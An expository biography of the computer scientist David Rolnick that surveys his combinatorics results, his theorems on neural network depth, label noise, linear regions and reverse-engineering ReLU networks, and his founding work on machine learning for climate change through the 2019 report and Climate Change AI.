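# David Rolnick's career, from applied mathematics at MIT to McGill and Mila

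## Who David Rolnick is and his early work in combinatorics

David Rolnick is a computer scientist at McGill University and at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, in Montreal. Rolnick works on machine learning, the building of programs that learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. Much of the work concerns neural networks, which are functions made of layers of simple units (neurons), with numerical weights set by training. Rolnick started out as a mathematician solving problems with no application in view, proved theorems about neural networks, and then helped to found an applied field that uses machine learning to address climate change. Rolnick was lead author of a 2019 report on the subject and is co-founder and chair of Climate Change AI, an organisation for people who work on machine learning and climate change together. MIT Technology Review, in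 *David Rolnick* (2021), called the report influential and honoured Rolnick as one of its innovators of the year.

The order of posts is the one that Rolnick, in *David Rolnick*, a short biography at McGill, sets out:

- Until spring 2012: undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a double major in mathematics and music.
- From 2012: Fulbright Scholar at the Freie Universität Berlin.
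- Until 2018: doctoral student at MIT, with a PhD in applied mathematics in 2018.
- In post in 2019: postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, on a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).
- By 2021: assistant professor at McGill and member of Mila.

David Rolnick received a Fulbright and an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship before completing the doctorate, and a postdoctoral fellowship afterwards. Mila's *David Rolnick* lists all three after the doctorate, as if they followed it. However, MIT News announced the Fulbright when Rolnick was about to finish the undergraduate degree, and *David Rolnick*, from the Boyden lab, one of the groups Rolnick worked in at MIT, connects the graduate fellowship with the doctoral research. Rolnick planned to spend the Fulbright in Berlin studying correlation polytopes with the geometer Günter Ziegler. Correlation polytopes are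 many-dimensional solids whose corners record every possible pattern of which events, out of a fixed list, happen together.

Before MIT, Rolnick was one of 12 winners of the 2008 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for which 505 students had qualified, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2008). Senator Leahy of Vermont told the Senate that two Vermonters had got that far, the first in the contest's 34 years (*U.S. Mathematical Olympiad*, 2008). The MAA reported that Joe Gallian, then its president, handed out the medals. Gallian later supervised Rolnick in an undergraduate research programme at the University of Minnesota Duluth, which led to two papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite or discrete structures. One is about graphs and the other is about sequences of whole numbers.

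### Builder against Painter

A graph here is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges), and the degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Ramsey theory studies how large a graph has to be before a given pattern must appear in a single colour, however someone colours the edges. In *Trees with an On-Line Degree Ramsey Number of Four* (2011), Rolnick studied a two-player version. Builder draws edges one at a time, between existing or new vertices, and Painter colours each edge red or blue as soon as it appears. The players agree on a goal graph beforehand, and Builder wins if a copy of it appears in a single colour.

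By Ramsey's theorem, Builder can always win an unrestricted game by drawing enough edges, so the game allows each vertex at most k edges. The on-line degree Ramsey number of the goal graph is the smallest k with which Builder can still force a win. For a path of two edges, the number is 2. With k = 1, no two edges can meet, so Builder cannot win. With k = 2, Builder can draw a triangle. Since there are only two colours, two of its three edges must match, and any two edges of a triangle meet to form the path.

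Butterfield and colleagues had already found every graph whose number is at most 3. In each of these graphs, either every component is a path or every component fits inside the claw, which is one centre joined to three leaves. Rolnick found every tree (a connected graph with no closed loops) whose number is exactly 4. These are the star with four leaves and, apart from paths and the claw, every tree in which no vertex has degree above 3 and no two vertices of degree 3 are neighbours.

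A short argument rules out all other trees. For each edge of the goal graph, take the smaller of the degrees at its two ends, and let m be the largest of these values. Butterfield and colleagues had proved that the number is at least Δ − 1 + m, where Δ is the largest degree in the graph. If two vertices of degree 3 are adjacent, the number is therefore at least 3 − 1 + 3 = 5. If the largest degree is 4, the bound is 3 + m, which equals 4 only when every edge ends in a leaf, so the tree is the star with four leaves. If the largest degree is 5 or more, the number is at least 5.

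The hard part is showing that Builder can win with four edges per vertex when the goal is a maple. Earlier bounds had narrowed the number to 4 or 5 for any maple with two or more forks, Rolnick's name for vertices of degree 3. The smallest such maple has seven vertices: two forks, one vertex between them, and two leaves on each fork. By Rolnick's theorem, its number is 4. Removing the middle vertex and joining the forks directly raises the number to 5.

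In Rolnick's proof, Builder repeatedly makes Painter choose between completing a blue maple and enlarging a red structure. Butterfield and colleagues had shown that Builder need only beat a "consistent" Painter, one whose choice depends only on the connected piece that contains the new edge. Against such a Painter, Builder can reproduce any structure already obtained as often as needed. Suppose this Painter colours a lone edge red. Builder then links ready-made pieces together in the shape of the maple. If every link is blue, the links form a blue maple and Builder wins. Painter must therefore colour some link red, and Builder uses that link to enlarge a red structure. Four lemmas give a procedure for growing a red maple this way. One lengthens a branch and the other three split it, and which of the three Builder needs depends on whether the next forks or leaves are an even or an odd number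 of edges away. Rolnick left open which graphs other than trees have number 4, and expected a full classification to be difficult.

### Stanley sequences

The other Duluth paper, *On the classification of Stanley sequences* (2014), concerns sequences with no three terms in arithmetic progression (equally spaced, such as 1, 4, 7). A greedy method builds one by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding the smallest larger number that does not complete a progression with two terms already in the sequence.

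The number 1 can be added, but 2 can't, because it would complete the progression 0, 1, 2. Next, 3 and 4 can be added, but 5, 6, 7 and 8 can't, because they would complete 3, 4, 5; 0, 3, 6; 1, 4, 7; and 0, 4, 8. A three-term progression that starts with two of the numbers 0, 1, 3, 4 can't go past 8, so 9 can be added, and so can 10. The sequence begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27 and consists of exactly the numbers with no digit 2 in base 3. There are $2^k$ such numbers below $3^k$, so doubling the position triples the term, and the nth term grows like $n^{\log_2 3}$, or about $n^{1.585}$.

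Other starting numbers give other sequences, and some look nothing like this. S(0,4), the sequence that starts from 0 and 4, goes 0, 4, 5, 7, 11, 12, 16, 23, with no digit rule that anyone has found. Andrew Odlyzko and Richard Stanley, who introduced these sequences in a Bell Laboratories memorandum of 1978, suspected that there are two kinds and nothing between them. In Rolnick's wording of the conjecture, the nth term $a_n$ of every Stanley sequence eventually follows one of two patterns:

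- orderly growth, with $\frac{c}{2}\,n^{\log_2 3} \le a_n \le c\,n^{\log_2 3}$ for some constant c;
- chaotic growth, with $a_n$ close to a constant times $n^2/\log n$, so that doubling the position multiplies the term by nearly four.

Odlyzko and Stanley got the second growth rate from a probabilistic argument that a sequence with randomly placed members would grow that way. For the first rate, they had considered only c = 1, but S(0,1,7) has c = 10/9.

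Growth is awkward to work with, because it concerns what happens in the limit and no finite stretch of a sequence settles it. Rolnick defined order by a local pattern instead. Number the terms $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$. The sequence is *independent* if there is a constant λ, its character, such that for every large enough k

$$a_{2^k+i} = a_{2^k} + a_i \quad (0 \le i < 2^k), \qquad a_{2^k} = 2a_{2^k-1} - \lambda + 1.$$

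By the first equation, the next $2^k$ terms are a copy of all the terms so far, moved up. The second fixes where the copy starts: double the last term and subtract λ − 1. Rolnick's example is S(0,2,5), which has character 4:

0, 2, 5, 6, | 9, 11, 14, 15, | 27, 29, 32, …

Doubling 6 and subtracting 3 gives 9, and the terms 9, 11, 14 and 15 are 0, 2, 5 and 6, each increased by 9. Doubling 15 and subtracting 3 gives 27, and the eight terms from 27 to 42 are the first eight terms, each increased by 27.

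A *regular* sequence satisfies a looser version of the same equations. Each new block copies the opening terms $a'_i$ of some independent sequence, the core, which need not be the sequence itself, and the blocks may begin a fixed number σ of places early:

$$a_{2^k-\sigma+i} = a_{2^k-\sigma} + a'_i, \qquad a_{2^k-\sigma} = 2a_{2^k-\sigma-1} - \lambda + 1.$$

Here λ is the character of the core. S(0,1,4) begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 11, 12, 14, 15, and the block 11, 12, 14, 15 is the first four terms of S(0), which are 0, 1, 3, 4, shifted up by 11. S(0,2,5) is also regular, with σ = 0, and is its own core.

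Orderly growth follows almost directly from the definition. For an independent sequence, the last term before position $2^{k+1}$ is $a_{2^k} + a_{2^k-1}$. By the second equation, the next term is $2a_{2^k} + (2a_{2^k-1} - \lambda + 1)$, which equals $3a_{2^k}$. So the term triples whenever the position doubles, as it does in S(0). A regular sequence has an extra multiple of $2^k$, which is too small to matter in the long run. Rolnick also proved that if the equations for an independent sequence hold at one sufficiently large k, they hold at every later one, so sixteen terms of S(0,2,5) are enough to determine how it behaves from then on.

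Before this, the only Stanley sequences proved to grow in an orderly way were S(0,3^k) and S(0,2·3^k), which Odlyzko and Stanley had described digit by digit. Rolnick showed how to construct many more, including by a product that combines an independent sequence with a regular one, and by shifting part of an independent sequence and recomputing the rest. He also found that removing 11 from S(0,1,4) leaves another Stanley sequence, generated from a longer list of starting numbers. Earlier researchers had assumed that one Stanley sequence could not contain another in this way.

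A small difference at the start can separate the two kinds of sequence. S(0,4) is the standard candidate for chaos, yet S(0,4,7), which at the start differs only in leaving out 5, is regular. Rolnick conjectured that every progression-free starting set can be made regular by adding a few well-chosen larger numbers.

### Where the conjecture stands

Rolnick proved that regular sequences grow in the orderly way and conjectured that all others grow in the chaotic way. The conjecture is still open. In *On the growth of Stanley sequences* (2014), Rolnick and Praveen Venkataramana noted that no one had yet proved chaotic growth for even one sequence. Rolnick and Richard Moy studied orderly growth further in *Novel structures in Stanley sequences* (2015), where they described well-structured sequences in terms of modular arithmetic.

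The chaotic half of the conjecture now looks doubtful in its exact form. Sothanaphan (2025), in *Irregular Stanley sequences plausibly do not have growth $\Theta(n^2/\log n)$*, computed 20,000 terms of S(0,4) and found that its growth rises and falls in waves that are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The peaks fit $n^2/\log n$ well, but the troughs fall further and further below it, perhaps towards $n^{1.9}$. If that continues, S(0,4) belongs to neither of the two types and the conjecture is false as stated. But the evidence is only nine peaks and eight troughs, and a fit that left the leading exponent free was too noisy to separate the peaks from the troughs. More computing will not help much, because the work multiplies with each new wave.

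Mathematicians can prove only a much weaker result. Every number that a Stanley sequence skips after its starting set completes a progression with two earlier terms. The first n terms form only about $n^2/2$ pairs, so they can exclude at most about that many numbers, and the nth term is at most about $n^2/2$. Saengrungkongka (2026), in *Sparse k-AP Covering Sets and the Arithmetic Kakeya Conjecture*, gives this as still the best known upper bound in September 2026. Finding the right bound remains on Paul Erdős's list of open problems.

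### Helly and Tverberg

Rolnick continued to work on combinatorics as a graduate student, in papers from 2015 and 2016 with Jesús De Loera, Pablo Soberón and others. The papers build on two classical theorems about convex sets, shapes that contain the whole segment between any two of their points. By Helly's theorem, if every three sets in a finite family of convex sets in the plane have a point in common, then the whole family does. By Tverberg's theorem, seven points in the plane can always be divided into three groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex sets around them) share a point. Both theorems extend to higher dimensions, with larger numbers in place of three sets and seven points. Rolnick and his co-authors wanted to guarantee more than a single shared point. In *Quantitative combinatorial geometry for continuous parameters* (2016) they proved versions that measure sets by volume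 or diameter, and in *Quantitative Tverberg theorems over lattices and other discrete sets* (2016) they worked out how many points guarantee a division whose hulls share at least k points of a discrete set such as the whole-number grid.

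## Doctorate at MIT and postdoctoral work at Pennsylvania

At MIT, Rolnick turned from combinatorics to neural networks, both artificial ones and those in the brain. The computer scientist Nir Shavit, the neuroscientist Edward Boyden and the physicist Max Tegmark advised the doctoral thesis, *Towards an integrated understanding of neural networks* (2018). Its premise is that little theory explains why either kind of network behaves as it does. Rolnick studied the expressivity of networks (which functions they can represent), their learning (which of those functions training finds) and their robustness (how well they perform on bad data). The thesis also includes algorithms for mapping how neurons in the brain connect.

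A neuron in an artificial network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of neurons in a layer. A shallow network has only one hidden layer. One popular activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

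### Multiplication and depth

Mathematicians have known since 1989 that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough, but the required width may be impractically large. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) asked why real networks need so few neurons and why depth helps. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible greyscale images of a million pixels, yet a network with thousands or millions of weights can tell cats from dogs. Part of their explanation comes from physics. The functions that matter in practice are often simple, such as polynomials of low degree, and complicated things in nature tend to form in stages. A network has to multiply to compute a polynomial, so they counted the neurons that multiplication takes.

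Four neurons can multiply two numbers u and v:

$$uv \approx \frac{1}{8\sigma_2}\Big[\sigma(u+v) - \sigma(u-v) - \sigma(v-u) + \sigma(-u-v)\Big].$$

Here σ is a smooth activation and σ₂ is the coefficient of x² in its Taylor series (its expansion in powers of x), which must not be zero. Each σ term is one neuron. The constants and odd powers cancel, the squares leave 8σ₂uv, and the remaining error is of fourth order. That error shrinks fast for small inputs, so the network first multiplies u and v by a small number λ and later divides the result by λ². With the exponential function as σ, the gate's answer to 2 × 3 is 6.131 for λ = 0.1 and 6.001 for λ = 0.01. (Lin and Tegmark already had this gate in a draft of August 2016, which doesn't list Rolnick as an author.)

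The same trick works for n numbers in one hidden layer, with one neuron for every way of putting plus and minus signs in front of the inputs. That makes $2^n$ neurons, and Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick proved that no smaller number is enough. For each subset of the inputs, their proof differentiates the product of all the inputs by every input in the subset. With two inputs, this gives x₁x₂ (for the empty subset), x₂, x₁ and 1. In general it gives $2^n$ different products, none of which is a combination of the others. The proof then uses a table with a row for each subset and a column for each neuron, where each entry is the product of that neuron's weights on the inputs in that subset. If some row were a combination of other rows, one of the derivatives would be a combination of the others, so all $2^n$ rows must be independent. A table can't have more independent rows than columns, so the layer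 needs at least $2^n$ neurons.

A deep network needs fewer neurons because it can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 numbers, it needs at most 160 neurons, while a single hidden layer needs 4,294,967,296.

*The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) extended the result to other polynomials. A term $x_1^{r_1}\cdots x_n^{r_n}$ takes exactly $\prod(r_i+1)$ neurons in one hidden layer, but at most $\sum(7\lceil\log_2 r_i\rceil+4)$ in a network with no limit on depth, which can reach high powers by squaring repeatedly. For example, the product of the squares of 20 inputs takes about 3.5 billion neurons in one hidden layer, but at most 220 in a deeper network. Greater accuracy requires different weights but no more neurons.

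For a sum of c such terms, a shallow network needs at least 1/c as many neurons as it would for the single term that needs the most, while a deep network needs no more than the total for all the terms separately. The exponential gap therefore remains for sparse polynomials, which have few terms. Some such restriction is necessary, because most polynomials in many variables have so many coefficients that they require many neurons at any depth.

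Rolnick and Tegmark also considered what happens between one hidden layer and unlimited depth. Their network splits the inputs into groups, multiplies each group in the first hidden layer, groups the results again for the next layer, and so on. With 100 inputs, the totals are:

| Hidden layers | How the network multiplies | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 100 inputs at once | $2^{100}$, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
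| 2 | ten groups of ten, then the ten results | 10 × 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 11,264 |
| 3 | 25 groups of four, then five groups of five, then the five results | 400 + 160 + 32 = 592 |
| 7 | in pairs | at most 400 |

Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* gives a figure of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, neurons for a two-layer network, but this covers only the second layer. Rolnick and Tegmark's general bound for multiplying n numbers with k hidden layers is of the order of $n^{(k-1)/k}\cdot 2^{n^{1/k}}$, and Quanta's figure leaves out the first factor. Rolnick told Quanta that depth works like an assembly line, and added that nobody should trust a shallow network with anything else if it can't even multiply. The theorem is narrower than that remark, because a shallow network can multiply three or four numbers well, and the number of neurons it needs becomes impractical only as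 the list gets longer.

Only the total for a single hidden layer is a proven minimum; the other three are what one particular construction needs. Rolnick and Tegmark conjectured that for a fixed number of layers no construction does much better, and tested the idea by training networks to multiply 20 numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 2 to keep the products manageable. The networks multiplied plain numbers, not polynomials as Quanta reported. They used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, and were trained with different depths and widths to minimise the absolute error of the answer. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about a million neurons for one hidden layer, 100 for two and 50 for three. In the experiment, the width a network needed fell steeply with depth, as predicted, and ReLU networks gave similar results. This doesn't settle the minimum, because when a trained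 network fails, good weights may exist that training didn't find.

The exact theorems also don't cover ReLU. They require an activation whose Taylor series has no missing terms up to a certain degree, and ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, where it has a corner. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it needs more pieces to follow a curve more closely. Rolnick and Tegmark counted only the neurons needed to compute a function given the right weights, and left open how hard those weights are to learn.

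### Wrong labels and merged neurons

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) studied how robust neural networks are to wrong labels in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, they took standard collections of labelled images and added many more examples with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that level, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 from pure guessing. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. A perceptron, which has no hidden layer, reached 40%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the best network was 85% accurate with ten random labels per clean one.

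They attribute this to random labels pulling the weights in different directions and roughly canceling out, while the correct labels all pull the same way. But more noise requires more data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The correct label also has to remain the most common one for its class, and the errors have to be random, since an adversary who chose them could do far more damage.

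*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved a theorem for the case where all wrong labels are equally likely. With K classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and the hundred-to-one experiment, with about 89% wrong labels, is just below that.

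The brain-mapping work was in connectomics, which reconstructs networks of neurons from microscope images. Images of a whole human brain would take up about a billion terabytes, so software traces the neurons, but it often fuses two into one. People spot these merge errors easily because the shape looks wrong. In *Morphological Error Detection in 3D Segmentations*, Rolnick, Meirovitch and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network called MergeNet to detect them too. MergeNet receives only the shape of a traced object, not the original image, in a window of 51 × 51 × 51 points.

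The researchers made examples of errors by fusing neighbouring objects, so nobody had to label errors by hand. On artificial merges it had not seen, MergeNet was right 77.3% of the time after training on a poor tracing and 90.0% after training on a better one. Training on both raised the second figure to 91.9%. MergeNet also found real merges, including some labelled "no merge" in its own training data, which fits the findings on wrong labels. It is less clear how often it catches real merges, because few hand-checked maps exist to score it against. The review *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019) describes other researchers' networks that found wrongly split neurons as well as merged ones.

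### How much of their capacity networks use

After the doctorate, Rolnick moved to the University of Pennsylvania on an NSF Mathematical Sciences Postdoctoral Research Fellowship. NSF expected to make 30 to 33 of these awards under the rules of the time. Konrad Körding was the sponsoring scientist for the project, *Theory of artificial and biological neural networks*. While at Pennsylvania, Rolnick led the 2019 climate report and also studied whether networks in practice use the capacity that depth gives them, a question the earlier work on depth had left open.

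Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured this by counting the straight pieces, or linear regions, of the function that a ReLU network computes. More regions allow a more intricate function. A network with all its weights set to zero has only one region. At the other extreme, Matus Telgarsky had built a network of 3n + 4 neurons whose graph is a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth. But when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the sawtooth network's weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

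They proved that in a network with random weights, as at the start of training, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A neuron creates a new break only where its input crosses the threshold set by its bias. With ordinary random weights, the input doesn't swing up and down enough to cross the threshold many times. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of breaks, whichever layer it is in, and the layers don't multiply the number of regions as they do in the sawtooth.

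Training could change this, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of several shapes on MNIST, to between 95% and 98% accuracy, and counted regions exactly along lines through the input space. At the start there was about one region per neuron. The number dipped early and then recovered, staying close to its starting value over 20 passes through the data. They speculated that regions grow while a network learns general patterns and shrink while it memorises individual examples, but said this needed more evidence.

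In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they went from lines to the whole input space. An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off, and there are about as many patterns in use as there are linear regions. For N neurons and n inputs, with N at least n, the average number of patterns per unit of volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where T depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the inputs and how spread out the biases are. Depth doesn't appear in the formula. The theorem can't guarantee that T stays small during training, but in experiments the number of patterns stayed close to its starting value, even when the networks had to memorise random labels and more patterns would have helped.

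The bound excludes nothing when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, as in an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 192 neurons. In that case it becomes $2^N$, the number of on-off patterns that N neurons can have. The comparison between deep and shallow networks is more informative. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the average number of regions grows similarly in both, and shallow networks had slightly more in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments.

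These findings are consistent with the theorems on multiplication, which concern the best possible weights, whereas Hanin and Rolnick studied typical ones. But they weaken the argument that deep networks succeed because they can express more. Hanin and Rolnick also cited Ba and Caruana, who had found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones. The number of regions is a rough measure, though, because two networks with equally many regions can compute very different functions, one of which may be far more useful.

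Other researchers have since extended the counts. The 2023 survey lists work on maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several sums, and on data that fill only a thin part of the input space. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), which cites both papers, examines *local complexity*, the density of regions near the data. The larger aim remains distant. In *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg (2026) still wrote that these networks were widely considered black boxes and that theory was well behind practice.

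### Recovering a network from its outputs

Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that the borders between linear regions can often be used to reconstruct the network itself. Many researchers had assumed that a network's weights interact in too complicated a way for anyone to work them out from its inputs and outputs alone. If someone can, a company that lets the public query its network may be exposing the network and perhaps some of its training data. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they record the output of a brain circuit and want to infer the connections inside.

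In a network with two inputs, the input space is a plane, and each neuron has a border in the plane where it switches between off and on. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the border is a straight line whose equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a scaling factor. For a neuron in a later layer, the border bends wherever it crosses the border of a neuron in an earlier layer, because one of the signals feeding the later neuron switches on or off there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

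Rolnick and Körding's algorithm uses this one layer at a time:

1. Query the network along random lines and home in on the points where the slope of the output changes. Each of these points lies on some neuron's border.
2. Query around each point to find the direction of the border there.
3. Check far away whether the border continues straight. If it does, it belongs to the first layer.
4. Follow the remaining borders to where they cross known ones, and measure the bends to get the next layer's weights.

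They proved that this recovers the number of layers, their widths and all the hidden weights and biases, apart from two ambiguities that no method can remove. The output stays the same if the neurons within a layer are reordered, or if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights halved. The proof requires that the borders of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. If they don't, the algorithm can't measure the weight between the two neurons, though in some cases the output doesn't depend on that weight's exact value.

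The experiments covered much less than the theorem. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, all to very high accuracy. Some of the networks were untrained, and others had been trained on MNIST or to memorise 1,000 random points. The number of queries needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to its width. In the second layer, the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. But by their account, nobody had previously recovered even the first layer of a fully connected network with two hidden layers.

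An owner who wants to keep a network secret can easily defend it by adding noise to the outputs. Attacking convolutional networks in this way is resource-intensive, and the method fails on networks with pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values and add breaks of their own. Rolnick and Körding expected later work to make the approach practical at scale. Carlini and colleagues proposed another algorithm for the problem at about the same time. According to *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023), Rolnick and Körding's method still had trouble with large networks and complex architectures.

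## The 2019 climate paper, Climate Change AI and Rolnick's public views

Rolnick turned to climate change during the Pennsylvania fellowship, while still proving theorems about ReLU networks. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Not Cool Ep 16* (2019), he said he had been talking with Yoshua Bengio and others at Mila about what machine learning could do for the climate, and that people elsewhere were having similar conversations. He thought these conversations could have an effect if they connected people who had useful skills with problems that needed them. He said many people in machine learning were "desperate to do good" and didn't know how.

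In December 2018 Rolnick organised a lunch on the subject at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. One of the speakers was Priya Donti, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on electricity grids. Donti later told Ezeilo, in *Tributaries with Subak*, that working between the two fields had sometimes felt isolating. Lynn Kaack, who had come to machine learning from climate policy, felt the same. People at the lunch wanted to do more than give talks, and Rolnick soon approached Donti about writing a paper.

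### Thirteen areas and three flags

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) came out in June 2019 with 22 authors. It surveyed where machine learning could help to reduce emissions or cope with a changing climate. Rolnick conceived and edited the paper with Donti, Kaack and Kelly Kochanski, who studied snow and polar science. These three and nine others researched and wrote the sections. Another nine gave expert advice, including Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Konrad Körding, Rolnick's sponsor at Pennsylvania. Rolnick said on the podcast that he needed so many co-authors because he knew far too little about the separate fields.

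The paper has 13 sections, in three groups:

| Group | Areas |
|---|---|
| Mitigation (reducing emissions) | electricity, transport, buildings and cities, industry, farms and forests, carbon dioxide removal |
| Adaptation (adjusting to the change that happens anyway) | climate prediction, effects on society, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) |
| Tools for action | individual action, collective decisions, education, finance |

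Some techniques recur across the areas. One is extracting facts from satellite images, such as where someone is clearing a forest illegally. Another is emulation, in which a machine learning model learns to imitate a slow physical simulation and then runs much faster. Kochanski gave clouds as an example. Some clouds cool the Earth and others warm it, depending on details too fine for a global climate model to compute. Researchers can simulate a few clouds in full detail, train a fast model on the results and put it inside the global model. They can't train on weather records alone and leave out the physics, because the records accumulate slowly and don't cover the climate of 2050 or 2100.

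Rolnick and colleagues attached flags to particular uses:

- *High Leverage*: experts in the field consider the problem a bottleneck, and machine learning suits it well.
- *Long-term*: the main effect will come after 2040.
- *Uncertain Impact*: the effect on emissions is unclear, or the use may have harmful side effects.

On the podcast, Rolnick called the last of these "high risk" and said it included technology that may never work, such as nuclear fusion. One use can carry several flags. Donti explained that the search for solar fuels, which store sunlight's energy chemically, could matter a great deal but might also fail.

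Self-driving cars show why a use that saves energy can still have an uncertain effect. They may drive more efficiently than people, but they also make it easier to travel by car instead of by train or bus. If each kilometre takes 20% less fuel, total fuel use still rises once people drive more than 25% further. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases demand so much that total consumption rises. Rolnick and colleagues argued that such cases need policies like a price on carbon to steer the technology. They also warned that the flags rest partly on their subjective judgement. The flags are a guide to where to look, and don't measure how many tonnes of emissions a use would save.

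### From weather data to a power plant

Forecasting for electricity grids carries the *High Leverage* flag. Electricity systems cause about a quarter of human greenhouse-gas emissions, and the power going into a grid has to equal the power coming out at every moment. Clouds can suddenly reduce the output of solar panels, and people switch on kettles when they like. Grid operators guard against surprises by keeping coal and gas plants running on standby, which emits carbon dioxide even when nobody needs their power. A good forecast makes some of that standby unnecessary:

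1. Researchers find out where the solar panels are. Germany keeps records of this and the United States doesn't, Rolnick told MIT Technology Review in 2021, so researchers there use machine learning to spot panels in satellite images.
2. They collect data on past weather, generation and demand, along with public holidays and even video of clouds passing over the panels.
3. A model learns from these how output and demand behave, and forecasts both for the coming hours or days. Ideally it also gives a margin of error.
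4. The operator uses the forecast to decide how much power each controllable plant should produce and how much capacity to hold in reserve.

Suppose a grid operator expects 1,000 megawatts of solar power this afternoon, but the forecast could be 200 megawatts too high, so the operator keeps 200 megawatts in reserve. If a better model halves the possible error, 100 megawatts is enough. Forecasts also help the operator decide when to charge batteries if there is too much sun, because a grid can usually store much less power than its panels can produce. Rolnick said the importance of forecasting surprised him, and that the most useful applications were often "really not sexy".

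The most accurate forecast isn't necessarily the most useful, because an error of 50 megawatts may cost nothing when a flexible plant has spare capacity and a great deal when every plant is at its limit. Rolnick and colleagues described a neural network that had been trained to minimise the cost of the resulting schedule instead of the average error, and suggested that the same method could minimise emissions. The method allows harmless errors in order to avoid expensive or polluting ones.

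The last step is harder than it looks in the diagram. Donti pointed out that machine learning researchers are used to trying something, failing and trying again, but a failed experiment on a grid can cut off the power. Engineers who set the output of power plants by hand also need to understand a forecast before they will rely on it.

### What machine learning cannot do

Rolnick and colleagues wrote that machine learning is "not a silver bullet", and they left out the areas where they saw no use for it. Rolnick gave the example of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases. Cutting them would have a huge effect, but it isn't clear how machine learning could help. For buildings, Kaack said the obstacle was usually people's behaviour, and cited estimates that existing technology could cut the energy use of some buildings by up to 90%, often paying for itself quickly.

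The paper makes the same point about climate technology in general, much of which has existed for years without society adopting it at scale. When the podcast's host asked how hopeful the authors were, Rolnick answered "I'm terrified", because technology can make decisions easier but society still has to make them. He objected, though, to treating doomed and saved as the only possible outcomes, since every reduction in emissions makes the outcome less bad.

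### Climate Change AI

Rolnick, Donti and Kaack founded Climate Change AI in June 2019, the month the paper came out. It began with almost no staff and still depends on volunteers from universities and industry. The three founders are its chairs and make up its board of directors, according to Climate Change AI. Eight of the nine authors who had advised on the paper joined its advisory board. The organisation became a US non-profit on 14 June 2021, exactly two years after its first workshop.

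That workshop took place at ICML, a machine learning conference in Long Beach, California, and another followed at NeurIPS in December 2019. MIT Technology Review credits Rolnick with leading the first climate workshops at three major AI conferences that year, but Climate Change AI dates the third, at ICLR, to April 2020. By the end of 2025, the organisation's calendar listed 13 workshops at these three conferences. Donti told Ezeilo that about 2,000 people took part in each of the recent online workshops.

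On 4 December 2019 the group held an event at COP25, the United Nations climate conference in Madrid, with Rolnick as a lead organiser. He told Thomas (2020), in *Why Tech Plays a Crucial Role in Climate Change Research*, that the UN had invited them and that they spoke to many policymakers there. He added that local governments deserve as much attention as national ones because their decisions also matter a great deal. Climate Change AI has held events at every UN climate conference from COP25 to COP30 in 2025.

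Climate Change AI's other programmes address obstacles researchers face. It announced a US$2 million grants programme in August 2021 and called for further proposals in November 2022. It also publishes a wish list of datasets that don't exist, are scattered among different owners or are held privately by companies. Its summer school began as a two-week online programme in August 2022, and in 2023 and 2024 it ran from June to August, partly in Montreal. Climate Change AI (2024) profiled participants from different backgrounds, including a sustainability consultant at PwC and someone working on wildlife conservation.

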